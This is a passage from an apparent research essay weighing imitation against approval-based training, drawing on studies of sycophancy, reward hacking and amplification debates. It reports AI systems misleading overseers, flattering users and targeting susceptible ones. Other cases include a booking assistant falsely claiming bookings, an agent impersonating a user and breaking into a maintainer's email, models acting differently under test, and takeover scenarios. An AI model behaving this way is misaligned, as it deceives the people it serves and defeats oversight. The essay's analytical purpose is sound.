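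In their next test, they put the missing-story faults back but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not return. The new model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference. The critics write in their summary that missing information was entirely responsible, which is more than this test supports.

They also ran no human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's arguments were on the 28% of questions it still got wrong. They did not rerun the task-specific reward model, which had the same blind spot and produced the 24.1-point rise. For programming, they only inspected the setup. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might itself encourage dense, unreadable code. The critique therefore weakens the 18.3-point rise on programs less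 than it weakens the reading results, but that rise comes from only ten raters and its statistical support is borderline (p = 0.049 for the increase in their error rate).

Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the reward model's information by design, although their paper doesn't mention this. The reading experiment represents ordinary training poorly, because a developer who noticed that the reward model lacked the story would supply it. It better represents Christiano's hard case, because the model couldn't do the task and the judge couldn't check it. Real people who had the story accepted about 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers. The critics' run shows how much changes when the model can do the task and the judge can check it.

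### Do raters prefer sycophancy?

The older claim that raters favour sycophancy comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Sharma's team labelled the features of answers in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowd workers' choices, and found by regression that people tended to prefer answers matching a user's beliefs. The team also found that some sycophantic features became more common as they optimised Claude 2 harder against a preference model. Their experiment on misleading people is weaker evidence about training because, as Wen and colleagues note, it used a model explicitly told to deceive.

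An answer that matches a user's beliefs may be right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta also graded the validity of each claim. In this table, a positive number means preferred answers showed the behaviour more often than rejected ones.

| Dataset | More agreeable overall | Agreed when it shouldn't have | Pushed back when it shouldn't have |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +2.3 | −2.5 |
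| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |

Most of raters' preference for agreeable answers disappears once warranted agreement is set aside. In Chatbot Arena, raters disliked unwarranted pushback about twice as strongly as they liked unwarranted agreement. Some of their apparent preference for flattery may be a reasonable objection to being wrongly contradicted.

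These results don't refute Sharma and colleagues, since the preference in HH-RLHF, which both teams examined, runs in the same direction, but they do make that preference much less alarming. Still, when only one of two answers in HH-RLHF agreed inappropriately, raters chose it about 58% of the time, and strong training can turn a preference of that size into a large change in behaviour.

The small numbers are also uncertain. On a subset of the answers from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the main AI grader counted 42.1% as inappropriate agreement and another grader counted 30.6%. That 11.5-point difference is much larger than the two-point gap. The team also examined ratings without training a model on them, so the table doesn't show how sycophantic a model trained on HH-RLHF would become.

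### When an AI judge writes the rules

Much approval training now uses a language model to judge answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a harmless-sounding rubric can reward sycophancy. From 3,602 values that AI systems express in real conversations, they picked 20 that seemed especially likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as empathy and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

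They then trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps under each rubric. The trained models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases under the emphasising rubrics and 36.9% under the opposing ones, a gap of 2.95 points. The gap was widest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The rate under a neutral rubric was 37.9%, so emphasising these values raised it by only about two points.

The team chose the 20 values because they expected them to cause trouble, so the 2.95 points should not be taken as an estimate for rubrics in general. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment still shows that a developer can reward sycophancy without intending to and without any human rater preferring it. A developer could probably spot the problem with the social harmony rubric by reading it.

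Sycophancy also depends on the information a model has about its user. The same team tested 14 finished models on 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

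The 6.97 points are a reason to distrust tests that leave out the user's profile. A chatbot that corrects an anonymous patient about ibuprofen might defer to one whose profile says she has managed her own pain for years. But the points don't measure the effect of approval training, because this experiment involved no training.

Without a profile, the rates ranged from 0.2% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 47.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 14 models presumably went through some form of approval training, so such training evidently doesn't determine how sycophantic a model ends up.

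### When users supply the reward

The clearest failure in a real product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

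The new version generally did well on standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, while the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the same approval that the new reward had just trained the model to get. If users give a thumbs-up to a reassuring answer about ibuprofen, training on those ratings makes the chatbot more likely to reassure them, and the test then records their approval.

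The episode is strong evidence that approval training can produce sycophancy on a large scale without anyone intending it, but weak evidence about how much users' thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't report a sycophancy rate for either version or any result for the update without those ratings.

In a 2024 experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, a model learned to target susceptible simulated users. Such a model would be hard to catch because a check might not include any susceptible users. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. But how easily a model can identify susceptible simulated users depends on how they were designed, so the experiment doesn't show how often ratings from real users teach a model to target them.

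Carroll co-wrote both that study and the critique of Wen and colleagues. In the critique, published in ICLR Blogposts, he and his co-authors accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but they doubt that we can learn much from the reading experiment about ordinary training on paid annotators' ratings. Their view seems a fair reading of the evidence so far.

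### How much comes from imitation

A model may be sycophantic before anybody rates its answers. Checking this requires the versions saved after each stage of training, which few developers release. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had released them.

Three tests measured sycophancy. In the first, the model answers a mathematical or medical question correctly, a simulated user argues against the answer, and the score is how often the model switches to a wrong one. In the second, the user states an opinion and asks which of two views the model supports. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50% would be neutral. The third measures how often the model, when giving personal advice, validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

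| Test | Model | Base model | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
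| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or indulges the user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

On opinions and advice, sycophancy rose by 8 to 35 points between the base model and the end of fine-tuning on demonstrations. Most of SmolLM3's rise on opinions came before fine-tuning, during an extra round of training after pretraining. Preference training then raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One of the larger increases after fine-tuning, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from reinforcement learning that rewarded passing automatic checks rather than winning anyone's approval.

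These results seriously weaken the usual view that approval training is the main source of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues' account of how preference training can amplify existing agreement still holds. But in these models, most of the agreement was present before preference training began, and the preference data did little to increase it.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about one of the same models. They asked OLMo 3 multiple-choice questions that it could answer, then challenged each correct answer with one of 11 messages, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The fine-tuned model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after it.

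The difference probably comes from the tests. Yang and colleagues' simulated user offered justifications and citations, and the fine-tuned model already gave way to these in 60.5% of cases before preference training added 3 points. Blank and colleagues mostly used plain insistence, which the fine-tuned model usually resisted, so sycophancy had more room to increase, and preference training added 20 points. Any single figure for the effect of preference training on sycophancy should come with a description of what the user said to the model.

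Blank and colleagues also made the cleanest comparison between imitation and approval-style training. OLMo 3's preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. When they instead trained the fine-tuned model only to imitate the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much as under DPO. Six other methods that use both answers in each pair raised it at least as much as DPO.

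For about half of the pairs in this data, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. No person had approved of sycophancy. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed sycophantic agreement. But the larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in under pressure.

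Blank and colleagues explain the transfer as follows. If model C writes every preferred answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

which is high for anything C does more readily than R. Training on the pairs therefore moves the learner towards C's habits and away from R's, including habits that no example displays. With s for each teacher's rate of sycophancy, the team predicted that the learner's own rate would follow ln(s_C/s_R), and across 15 pairs of teachers this fitted well (R² = 0.76). Training on the larger Qwen model's answers as preferred gave a rate of 35%. With the labels reversed, the rate was 0.6%.

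A model trained by imitation learns to give answers like the preferred ones, whereas a model trained on pairs learns how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones and can exaggerate the difference. If the medical chatbot's developer always prefers a senior doctor's answers to a student's, the chatbot might also learn the senior doctor's habit of humouring patients, even if no patient in the data needed humouring.

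### Two kinds of giving way

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers disagree partly because they count two behaviours as one. A model may defer to a claim in the question, or it may abandon its answer after the user objects. Yao and colleagues tested for both behaviours in 13 versions of open models from five families.

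For claims that come with the question, they measured the model's lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer over the one the user suggests:

$$\text{lead} = \ln\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}$$

The push is how much of this lead the suggestion removes, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, if a base model has a lead of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 1.5, it switches. If later training raises the lead to 6 and the push to 3, the model stops switching, even though the suggestion now moves it twice as far. In the real models, training after the base stage multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, so a fall in the rate of switching may reflect only a larger lead.

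By the push measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. This order mostly held after later training. When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models largely kept their correct answers. Every later version gave up more of them than its base did, even among answers held equally firmly.

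The models already had this habit after fine-tuning on demonstrations. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned version gave way most, and preference training reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the habit grew at every stage. Tülu 3 also gave way slightly less after preference training in two other tests, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Blank and colleagues.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their released versions, using misleading cues such as a suggested answer or a fake earlier reply. In four of five families, the base model followed the cue less than 5% as often as the released version. This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models often follow suggestions, though differences in the prompts may explain the discrepancy. The comparison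 also can't separate the effects of imitation and approval training, because the released models had gone through both.

The fifth family, Qwen 2.5, is an exception, because its base model followed cues even more often than the released version did. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. The researchers couldn't test whether this was the cause, but a model that imitates text from sycophantic assistants could become sycophantic before any fine-tuning.

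The same problem affects the evidence on imitation generally, because sycophancy that seems to come from imitation could be an indirect effect of approval training. Yang and colleagues note that much of the fine-tuning data in their three models came from leading AI systems that had gone through approval training. As a first check, they measured how strongly different datasets activate an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. For all three models, human preference data from outside their training recipes scored lower than their own fine-tuning or preference data. This is only a hint, because they didn't train a model on the outside data.

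Imitation alone can produce most of the sycophancy that these tests measure, at least when the demonstrations come from other assistants. It is still unknown whether imitating a careful doctor would do the same. A perfect imitator would give in to patients exactly as often as the doctor does, and a developer can count how often that is.

### Why the amounts differ

How much sycophancy approval training produces depends partly on who rates the answers. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, while the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF judged answers as if they had asked the questions themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that as the stakes went from low to high, the preference for agreeable answers grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The two datasets also differ in other ways. But if the pattern is real, users favour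 agreeable answers most when a wrong answer would do the most harm, and paid raters who only imagine being the person asking are safer judges.

What the rater can see matters at least as much. The missing story is one example, and raters also can't see effects that appear only after they give their rating. In its first statement on GPT-4o, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

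The effect also grows as training optimises harder for the score. In the experiment with AI judges, the gap between the emphasising and opposing rubrics was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and it was still widening when training stopped. A developer who checked for sycophancy at step 250 would have seen little more than a third of the final gap, and might reasonably have decided the rubric was fine.

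## Comparing the two failures and choosing a regime

A developer must still choose how to train a model that can neither copy its overseer well nor be trusted when trained on the overseer's approval. Researchers have debated which failure is worse mainly in the context of amplification, where the overseer consults copies of the model being trained. Suppose a doctor answers patients' questions with the help of ten copies of a chatbot. The developer can train the chatbot to write what the doctor wrote (imitative amplification) or to write what the doctor, with the same help, rates highly (approval-based amplification). Copies of the improved chatbot then replace the previous ten, and the process repeats.

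### The tree of humans

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares the two by asking what a perfect learner would become under each. The argument for imitation below also takes some steps from a post Hubinger wrote the same year.

1. Under imitation, a perfect learner does what a human would do with the help of copies of that same learner. Written out in full, this is a tree of humans who can each pass questions on to more humans. Researchers call it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".
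2. The tree contains nothing but people, and the developer chooses and instructs them, so we can reason about what it will do.
3. Under approval, a perfect learner gives answers that please a human who consults an earlier model. That model gives answers that please a human who consults a still earlier one, and so on down.
4. People's approval can be gamed, and any model in the chain might be gaming it.
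5. So we have some reason to trust the best possible imitator, and no similar reason to trust the best possible approval-seeker.

No real model reaches either optimum, but Hubinger thinks the optimum matters because models keep getting better at whatever they are trained to do. A training measure that works for today's models can fail when stronger models optimize it further. This is less likely if we know that a model with a perfect score would be safe.

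The fourth step gets worse with amplification, because the doctor now relies on the models while judging them. If each of the ten copies independently misleads her 2% of the time, about 18% of the verdicts used to train the next chatbot rest on at least one misleading answer.

The second step is open to doubt too. William Saunders, who worked on amplification, described the fear that an input such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat could corrupt a person in the tree, who could then pass it on to others. Hubinger grants that the people might carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose, but expects careful instructions to prevent most of this.

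Approval can also become a form of imitation if the doctor writes her own answer first, then rates the chatbot's answer by how close it is to hers. Hubinger mentions this in a footnote, but has doubted elsewhere that it would stop the gaming, because the doctor still reads the chatbot's answer before she rates it. A persuasive chatbot might convince her that its answer was what she had meant all along.

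Hubinger's argument has a problem in the hard case because, according to another footnote, the learner becomes the tree only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A chatbot that can't copy one doctor is far from being able to copy a tree of them.

### Takeover as a bad imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) consider only the worst outcome, in which an AI takes control of humanity and then causes or allows its extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitator of any human and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this.

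Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. In one, a predictor seizes resources to predict better. In another, it believes it is continuing a story about a superintelligence, and in a third, it suspects that alien minds are generating its data. The other three arguments are more relevant here.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach, argued that a model must be able to plan if it can simulate a person planning, and that the planner inside it might then work out that its best plan is to take over. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model can work out a plan without carrying it out. The imitator also needs only the ordinary, slightly lazy planning that people do.

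Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent could form inside a network, behave well during training to protect itself, and pursue its own goals afterwards. They were writing about reinforcement learning, but others have applied the idea to imitators. Cohen and Hutter argue that such an agent's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would do that job just as well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive and that some network designs complicate it.

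David Krueger's argument, the closest to our problem, is that an imitator shown how a person achieves X might instead learn to "achieve X as well as possible", because that is often a simpler idea than "achieve X the way this person would". Cohen and Hutter find it odd to imagine that a system smart enough to take over the world couldn't distinguish human plans from optimal ones.

An unevenly capable model is odd in roughly that way, since it is far above human level at some things and can't reproduce a human at others. But I don't think this rescues Krueger's argument, because the model only needs to make an easy distinction. A chatbot that can't match a haematologist's judgement about doses can surely still tell the difference between giving a medical consultation and staging a coup. So Cohen and Hutter's conclusion holds up better for a mediocre imitator than their premise about imitating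 well would suggest.

The argument covers only the risk of an AI taking over the world, and a patient may still come to harm if a chatbot makes up a bleeding rate. It also applies only to pure imitators. Cohen and Hutter contrast these with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous, and today's assistants go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to imitate.

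### How much goodness survives an imperfect copy

Yudkowsky set out a more general doubt about imitation in a 2018 exchange with Christiano. He agrees that an exact copy of a good person would be as good as the person, and thinks this is the most interesting thing about Christiano's approach. If you ask a system for a program that solves a Rubik's cube, you can check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also, say, make the computer's memory send out phone signals. An exact imitator wouldn't add the signals unless the person would.

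But exact imitation is a lot to ask. To play Go so much like the old master Shuusaku that a scholar couldn't tell the difference is harder than to beat him. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator and still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Real imitators will therefore be inexact, and Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious how quickly the safety drains away as they get less exact. It depends on the kind of inexactness:

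- If the copy is exactly like Christiano but 5 IQ points dumber, most of the safety remains.
- If the copy's outputs are merely close to his by some numerical distance, a clever adversary could do a great deal within that distance.
- If the copy merely passes for human with a human judge, nothing rules out harms that a human can't detect.

The usual training objective has a numerical distance built in, and we can work out what it guarantees. Let d be the amount, in nats per answer, by which the chatbot's average loss exceeds a perfect imitator's. Let m be the total probability it gives to answers the doctor would never write. Then

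$$m \le 1 - e^{-d}$$

The chatbot does something the doctor would never do at most 1% of the time if d is 0.01, but the limit rises to 95% if d is 3. On a 300-token answer, 3 nats is an excess of only 0.01 nats per token. The formula gives only the worst case, and most answers the doctor would never write are harmless, but the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful long before the copy looks bad. The developer also can't measure d directly, because nobody knows what loss a perfect imitator would have.

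Christiano agreed that nobody can rely on perfect imitation. His weaker hope was that imperfect copies would "mess up all over the place" without steering towards anything harmful. A good enough overseer would check for harmful steering.

When the learner is weak, I think the remaining argument for imitation is that it doesn't select for mistakes that get past the doctor, whereas approval training does. We can't say that the model has copied her good judgement. The advantage is also limited, because a mistake can be convincing by accident, as when a model that has picked up the doctor's manner writes its invented facts in that manner.

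### When the overseer outgrows the learner

Christiano and Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on amplification, moved from imitation to approval. According to Wei Dai, who had discussed the question with Christiano, Saunders and Hubinger by email, the main reason was that amplification eventually makes the overseer so strong that no version of the model could reproduce what they do. The closest available copy may then be useless, like the block-stacking robot that copies only the failures, unless someone devises a rather sophisticated definition of "close".

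For the medical chatbot, this could happen in the first round. It would have to write in one pass what took a doctor and ten chatbots an hour. If it succeeded, it would next have to match what the doctor could write with ten copies of the improved chatbot. Approval feedback requires only the best answer the chatbot can give, so it avoids this problem.

Christiano also points out that copying an expert exactly is generally harder than doing the expert's task. Language models have a further difficulty because they write one token at a time. At each step, an imitator must predict what the expert would write next, given the text so far, which can be harder than producing a whole answer in some other way.

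Dai answered the main objection by suggesting that the overseer could simplify, as a teacher does for a child. The overseer could make the demonstrations gradually harder, back off when the model stopped learning, and try another way of improving its work. Dai got no reply to this. The distillation experiments give the suggestion some support, since student models did best on solutions in which every token was already among their likelier guesses. Christiano had suggested something similar in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. But a doctor who simplifies her work for the chatbot may leave out the things that make her good at difficult cases, so simplifying gives up some of the strength that amplification was meant to add.

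Approval feedback may also make better use of people, who can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have written. But they may also approve ideas that sound good and don't work, and Hubinger points out that it matters how soon these fail. The developer will notice quick failures, but if a treatment plan takes ten years to do its damage, approval training will look like the better method until then.

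Christiano gave one more argument for preferring approval. The only reason he saw to avoid it was that the overseer might not be able to tell what had gone into an output. He thought every approach had to solve this problem anyway to prevent the worst failures, so imitation had no advantage. But this argument assumes that someone has solved the problem. In the hard case nobody has, because the model can already fool its overseer, so by his own reasoning, there is a reason to avoid approval.

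### Imitate where you can

As a compromise, Saunders proposed using imitation as much as possible and approval only when necessary. He thought that if people can solve a problem by breaking it into steps, without searching through possible answers for the one that scores best, then imitating those steps is probably safer.

He worried that many problems may have no such solution. Suppose a patient has a rare combination of illnesses, and nobody knows how to derive the right treatment. The doctor can still ask her copies of the chatbot to propose 10,000 plans, have other copies score them, and pass on the winner. A chatbot that imitates her faithfully learns to produce the plan with the highest score. This brings back approval-seeking, even though every step of the training was imitation. If one plan in 10,000 is bad but gets an undeserved top score, the search has a 63% chance of finding at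 least one such plan.

Hubinger proposed telling the people in the tree not to run searches like that, and treated the lost ability as separate from safety. Dai objected that on those terms anyone can make the tree safe, for example by telling everyone in it to answer only simple arithmetic questions. He argued that a claim of safety is meaningful only when it specifies a level of ability. Hubinger accepted this and restated his view, saying that a tree of carefully instructed people is more likely to be too weak than unsafe.

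That seems right to me, but a developer still faces Saunders's question. Approval is tempting mostly on tasks where imitation is too weak, and the safety of imitation doesn't help on those tasks.

### Approving the plan before it happens

In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI with brain-like algorithms might work, revived a different part of Christiano's programme: approval-directed agents, which choose actions based on predicted approval. He sees some promise in them, though he thinks amplification would never produce very powerful AI.

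Byrnes starts from an analogy that Abram Demski drew in 2018. An agent that maximises the output of its own utility function has a reason to rewrite the function so that it gives a higher number. You can prevent this by having the agent judge each plan with its current function, which gives a plan to rewrite the function a low score. Similarly, an agent that maximises a person's later rating has a reason to deceive the person. If the agent instead judges each plan by what the person would think of that plan now, before being deceived, a plan to deceive scores badly.

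His evidence that a mind can work this way comes from people. For example, Alex might admire Hugh, who cares a lot about honesty. Alex could perhaps trick Hugh into thinking he is honest. But as soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, feels ashamed and drops the idea, even if he is sure he would get away with it.

Byrnes raises two obvious problems, both taken from Demski. No real person can review the millions of plans an agent considers, so the agent needs a learned stand-in for the person, and the stand-in may be wrong. The stand-in also knows only what the person knows, so it can't judge a plan that relies on physics the person has never heard of. Dai added that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is really good, nothing corrects it. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution, and says he doesn't know whether the idea leads to safe AI.

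The idea could help an unevenly capable model because it is much easier to predict that a doctor would object to "cite a study that I made up" than to write what she would have written. A model that can't imitate her work might still imitate her objections. But this helps only if the model represents its plan honestly. If a chatbot guesses a citation without registering that it is guessing, it has no plan to make one up, so the imagined doctor has nothing to reject.

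### Christiano's warning about high scores

Christiano helped invent the standard method of approval training and took its side in the dispute over amplification. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety in Toronto, and opened by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as unable to stop them as you or I would be to stop the US military.

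*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton described training on human ratings as a temporary band-aid, because it gives a model an incentive to score highly but doesn't teach it to help people. As an example of where this leads, Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge, and a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

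This is alarming, and it shows that a current model will mislead a person who is checking its work. It is less clear as evidence about the choice between imitation and approval, because the agent was trying to finish a task and the maintainer wasn't rating it. We also can't tell from the account whether human ratings or automatic checks had the effect, since both reward high scores. There was no imitation-trained agent with the same abilities for comparison.

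Christiano didn't propose going back to imitation either, at least in the summary that accompanies his interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*. He expects better graders, and fixes for the ways models game them, to help for the next few generations of models. Both keep the scoring and try to make it harder to cheat. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. So the warning implies that getting approval training wrong would do more harm, without showing that imitation would work.

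### A worked choice

For ordinary errors, a developer can compare the two regimes with simple arithmetic. The numbers here are invented for illustration. There are 1,000 tasks, and the overseer checks every output before anyone uses it. The imitation-trained model gets 300 tasks wrong, and she accepts 10% of those. The approval-trained model gets only 200 wrong, but she accepts 65% of them. An error she catches costs 1, because she has to do the task herself. An error she accepts costs L. The totals are

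$$\text{imitation: } 30L + 270 \qquad\qquad \text{approval: } 130L + 70$$

so imitation is cheaper when L is more than 2. The answer changes a lot with the false acceptance rates:

| Imitation's errors accepted | Approval's errors accepted | Cost of imitation | Cost of approval | Imitation is cheaper when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 30L + 270 | 130L + 70 | L > 2 |
| 10% | 15% | 30L + 270 | 30L + 170 | never |
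| 40% | 65% | 120L + 180 | 130L + 70 | L > 11 |
| 50% | 65% | 150L + 150 | 130L + 70 | never |

In the second row, the overseer is hard to fool, so approval wins because it is more accurate. In the last row, imitation's errors are so close to an expert's style that the overseer accepts half of them, and approval wins again even though she accepts a larger share of its errors.

To get a general rule, write N for the number of errors and A for the number the overseer accepts. Each regime then costs N + A(L − 1). If approval makes fewer errors but gets more of them accepted, imitation is cheaper when

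$$L > 1 + \frac{N_{\text{imitation}} - N_{\text{approval}}}{A_{\text{approval}} - A_{\text{imitation}}}$$

The numerator is the number of extra errors that imitation makes, and the denominator is the number of extra errors that get past the overseer under approval. If no more errors get past the overseer under approval than under imitation, approval is the better choice for any L of at least 1.

The 10% in the first row makes imitation look better than it did on Wen and colleagues' reading task, where the rates were 41% for imitation and 65% after approval training. With those rates and the same invented error counts, L has to be above about 15.

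The number of errors matters just as much. Approval training hardly improved correctness in that experiment, and if both models make the same number of errors, imitation is the better choice whenever L is above 1. But in the critics' corrected rerun, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, which would cut the errors per 1,000 questions from 510 to 280. If people accepted 47% of the errors before training, as they did in the original version of that setup, approval would be the better choice at every L unless they accepted more than 85% of the errors that remained. Nobody has measured that rate, and I think it is one of the most important unknowns in this debate.

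We can also test Saunders's compromise. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 tasks are routine and 400 are hard. Imitation gets 20 routine tasks and 280 hard ones wrong, while approval gets 50 routine tasks and 150 hard ones wrong, with the false acceptance rates from the first row. Imitation is clearly better on the routine tasks. On the hard tasks, the total loss is 28L + 252 for imitation and 97.5L + 52.5 for approval, so falling back on approval makes sense only if L is below about 2.9.

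The overseer could also do the 400 hard tasks herself, at a cost of 400. This is the best option when L is above about 5.3. For the warfarin question, a caught error takes a doctor a few minutes and an accepted one can put a patient in hospital, so L is far higher than that, and with these numbers a medical chatbot should fall back on the doctor.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

The calculation assumes that the overseer checks every output. If nobody checks, all errors reach users, and the loss is 300L for imitation and 200L for approval. Approval is better in this case because it is more accurate. Its persuasiveness matters only if users would have caught some of the errors themselves.

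The comparison also treats every accepted error as equally bad. At L = 1.5, the total loss is 265 for approval and 315 for imitation, a difference of 50. Suppose approval training adds a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster over the whole batch of tasks. If the disaster would add a loss of more than 50,000, imitation becomes the better choice. To rule out a risk that small with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 batches, or three million tasks, without a disaster. Cohen and Hutter's argument and Christiano's warning are both about this kind of risk, and they have to rely on reasoning because no practical test would settle the question.

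An average rate can also hide a small group of susceptible users, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations. The talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* describes a booking assistant from the same experiments that told users it had made their booking when it hadn't. A tester who never checks with the restaurant would count that as a success.

False acceptance can also rise during training, so a rate measured beforehand may be far too low by the end. Suppose L = 5 and the overseer accepts 15% of the model's errors in an early test. The developer expects a loss of 320 from approval and 420 from imitation, and therefore chooses approval. By the end of training the overseer accepts 65% of errors, and the actual loss is 720.

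Testing again at the end helps as long as the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, but developers can no longer safely assume this. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's remark that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they infer the evaluator is looking for. A chatbot that recognised the planted-error test might give its plainest answers there, and the developer would then put too low a number into the formula.

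## Giving demonstrations that the model can copy

So far the doctor has worked as she always does, and the chatbot has had to copy her or win her approval. For the hard case, Christiano proposes that she change how she works. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he describes this as a game between one person and two AI systems.

### How the game works

Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI in training, and Eva is another AI that acts as judge. They need a task, such as writing an explanation of a certain quality, but nobody needs a formal test of whether an attempt succeeded. Each round goes like this:

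1. Hugh does the task. He has to do it properly, but within that limit he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
2. Arthur makes its own attempt and tries to make it look like Hugh's.
3. Eva sees both attempts and guesses which is which.

If Eva guesses right, Eva scores 1 and Arthur scores −1. If Eva guesses wrong, the scores swap. So if Eva is right with probability p, its average score is 2p − 1, which is zero when it does no better than chance. Hugh has no score.

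Without Hugh's part, this is a generative adversarial network, a standard method in which one network learns to produce data that another can't tell from real examples. Normally the real examples are fixed, but Christiano adds a demonstrator who cooperates.

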